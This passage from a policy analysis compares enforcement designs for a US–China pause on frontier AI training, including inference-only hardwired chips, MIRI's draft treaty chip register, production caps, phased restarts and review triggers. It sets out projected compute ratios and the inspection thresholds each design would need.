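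Restricting inference chips to approved models may matter most. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, so a laboratory with many unrestricted inference chips could use them for that step and save its few remaining training chips for updating the weights. Chips that ran only approved models would prevent this because they would not run the updated model.

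#### What it would do to the balance

If chips last five years, the United States would still have about 34 million H100-equivalents of training-capable chips after two years, and China would have 3.3 million. After four years, they would have 22 million and 1.6 million. The US lead would stay near 10 to 1 for two years and rise to about 14 to 1 after four, because a larger share of China's chips are old. After five years, both stocks would be gone, and a secret fleet of 240,000 H100-equivalents would be the largest training fleet in the world.

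When the pause ended, each country would have to start making training chips again. American companies would probably get them sooner, because TSMC finishes chips much faster than SMIC. A hardwired pause would hold the balance while it lasted but leave American companies' manufacturing advantage intact.

The balance could be better for China in inference. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, find that generating answers takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory, so ordinary AI chips use less than 10% of their arithmetic capacity for this work. Chips designed around memory would rely less on SMIC's transistor density, where Huawei is weakest. Chips with a model's weights built in could do without HBM, but they would probably need more of SMIC's wafers.

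#### Whether it could cover Chinese factories

The proposal relies on chokepoints such as ASML's EUV machines and Zeiss's mirrors. Controlling these would not stop SMIC, which makes AI chips with DUV machines already in China. Fithian, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, says China still needs foreign components for its lithography machines. He thinks outsiders could slow China down a lot if it refused to join, but he and his co-authors study only a pause that both governments want. China's consent is therefore essential, especially for a ten-year pause, because by the end of it China could be making 7 nm-class chips on its own machines.

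With consent, inspectors could probably cover the main plants. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that monitoring new chips is feasible because so few factories make them, and that it would become much harder if production spread. China's production is spreading, but roughly a dozen firms still own the logic, memory and packaging plants that matter.

Inspectors would have to tell different chips apart on the same production line. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that they could check that advanced lines made only chips not specialised for AI, such as phone processors. This seems right, because phone processor dies and AI dies differ greatly in size. It would be much harder to tell an inference-only AI die from one that can also be used for training. Inspectors would need to compare the approved design with the masks in use, then test finished chips.

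Memory plants would be easier to monitor if approved chips didn't use HBM, since any large HBM production would then look suspicious. If approved chips did use it, inspectors would have to follow the stacks from CXMT to the packaging lines and account for each one. A secret supplier would have to hide its etching and stacking equipment as well as the wafers.

Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge in the English version of their article, in Mint, that a pause might not last without a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories. Beijing would have another reason to hesitate, because inspectors at SMIC would see its yields, its spare parts and the sources of its machines, which Washington could use to tighten export controls later. Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman that treats this problem as a reason arms control is rare. His model leaves it out, so it may underestimate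 the drawbacks of monitoring.

American chip companies would also have to abandon their product plans. Beijing might still prefer these terms to a training-only pause under export controls, because America would otherwise add more than 100 million H100-equivalents of training-capable chips in two years.

### Registering chips and capping stocks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site. Countries would also have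 to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Monitoring would begin at the factories that make logic dies and HBM, then continue through testing, packaging and installation. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft would generally allow chip sales between member countries, but the United States and China would both have to consent to any transfer of chipmaking machines. The United States could therefore keep its current restrictions on those machines indefinitely.

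The draft's articles on chips set no cap on how many each country may hold. They do allow the governing council to limit annual production enough to replace old chips and permit modest growth. The form of the limit would matter a great deal:

| Limit on production | US lead after two years | US lead after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Replace retired chips only | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Both stocks may grow by the same percentage | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
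| Each country may add 2 million H100-equivalents a year | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The last row assumes that China can make or buy its full allowance. American negotiators would probably prefer equal percentages, which would preserve the ratio but let the absolute gap grow. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for equal numbers.

The draft also restricts research that improves AI chips or how factories make them. If the technical body banned that research outright, SMIC would have to stop developing N+4, and China's EUV programme would probably have to stop too. Nvidia and TSMC would face the same ban, but they would start it much further ahead. Beijing might object to such a ban more than to the register.

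#### How small a violation inspectors would have to find

A strict limit on training makes factory inspections less useful for catching a single violation. The table uses the same yields and one-year run as before. Its second row applies the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year.

| Secret run lasting one year | H100-equivalents | Logic wafers | HBM wafers |
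|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run expected by January 2027 | 240,000 | 24,000 | 190,000 |
| Same capability after two more years of better software | 27,000 | 2,700 | 21,000 |
| A run of 10²⁴ operations | 80 | 8 | 60 |

Nobody could detect eight missing wafers by counting a factory's total output. *Is a pause enforceable?* raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police. For factory inspections, that point is probably far above 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore also relies on other safeguards, including intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, visits to suspected sites and a ban on research into more efficient training. A training-only pause would leave that research legal, so a cheater would need fewer chips every year.

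Data centres have a similar threshold. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. China could hide a fleet of chips across many small sites, but training a single model across them would be slower and harder.

A register would also reveal the smuggled chips. Chinese owners would be unlikely to declare them if they expected to lose them or be punished, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty. That would be hard to defend in Washington, because perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

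Lack of political support is the largest obstacle. Scher and colleagues say that governments don't yet have the will to adopt the treaty and that adopting it would give up the American technological lead. A production limit would also leave American companies with data centres and supply contracts they could no longer use as planned.

### Rules for ending the pause

Even terms that hold the balance during a pause could produce a dangerous race when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that computing power keeps growing while training is paused, so laboratories can make up some of the lost progress afterwards. That faster progress could raise the risk of catastrophe if risk grew more than proportionally with speed. If chip factories ran freely for two years and each country gave its largest training run the same share of its chips as before, the largest American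 run could be five times its pre-pause size as soon as training resumed, while the largest Chinese run could be only about twice its pre-pause size.

A phased restart would raise the limit gradually. If the limit began at 3 × 10²⁷ operations and doubled every three months, a Chinese developer using a quarter of the country's chips for a 100-day run could keep up for only about three months. If the limit doubled once a year, the developer could keep up for about a year, or longer if Chinese chip production grew quickly. American companies would dislike an equal limit because it would keep them from using their larger stock of chips, and they would have the same incentive to cheat as Chinese companies.

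The pause could also give way to permanent rules on training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference until the government has rules for resuming training. This would reduce the risk of a sudden race, but the pause could last longer than planned if the rules were late.

#### A review based on Chinese output

Washington might want the right to review the agreement if China made too many chips. The best trigger would be wafer starts, because they give five to eight months' warning before the chips exist. For example, the trigger could be 80,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027, well above the 55,000 that SemiAnalysis expects from CXMT without a pause.

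Inspectors would need regular counts from CXMT, XMC, SMIC and Hua Hong, and the number of stacks reaching packaging plants. In this example, China would have to hide any HBM wafers above 80,000 a month to avoid a review. It could disguise some as ordinary DRAM at first, but not once it began etching and stacking them.

Beijing would be unlikely to accept a trigger that applied only to China. A two-sided trigger might require a review if the American lead fell below 8 to 1 or rose above 12 to 1. If building continued as forecast, the lead would reach about 16 to 1 by the end of 2027. American production would set off the review within a year, long before Chinese production could.

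#### How soon to review the terms

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. It requires a review every three years, which would be too long to wait in a two-year pause. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and either give up its AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines or make them permanently inoperable. The United States and China both seem very unlikely to do that.

Gan's results suggest much earlier reviews. In his main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for at least one side after 18.9 months, because growing computing power leaves less time to respond to cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. He assumes both countries' computing power doubles every six months, so it grows about ninefold in the first 18.9 months. China's stock would take about four years to grow that much on the forecasts used here, so a Chinese breakout may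 become dangerous much more slowly than in his example. But America's stock would grow fivefold in two years, and Gan notes that a shorter warning of American cheating could end the agreement sooner.

This is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan says the plan includes declared chip stocks, inspections and audited clusters. Regular reviews could strengthen the monitoring as computing power grew, but they would also give each government a chance to leave the pause.

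### How the terms compare

The ratios below assume that American chip building continues wherever the terms allow it. The ratios for the hardwired pause include only chips that can train models.

| Terms | US lead after two years | US lead after four years | Likely objector | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories free, export controls kept | 24 to 1 | 11 to 1 | Beijing | Large data centres and their electricity use |
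| China buys 9.6 million H100-equivalents in the first two years | 10 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 | Congress | Chip shipments and rough totals for Chinese output |
| Hardwired pause | 10 to 1 | 14 to 1 | American chip companies; Beijing over inspections | Chip designs, masks, HBM stacks and existing training chips |
| Registered stocks, with production only to replace old chips | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | American chip companies and cloud providers | Every large cluster, plus logic, HBM and packaging output |
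| Registered stocks, with equal additions of 2 million a year | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Washington | The same as for replacement only |
| Factories free, with a phased restart | 24 to 1, but equal limits on run size at first | 11 to 1, but equal limits on run size at first | American AI companies | Large training runs after the pause |
| Factories free, with a review if the lead leaves a set range | 24 to 1 unless the review changes the terms | 11 to 1 unless the review changes the terms | Washington | Wafer starts, HBM stacks and chip stocks in both countries |
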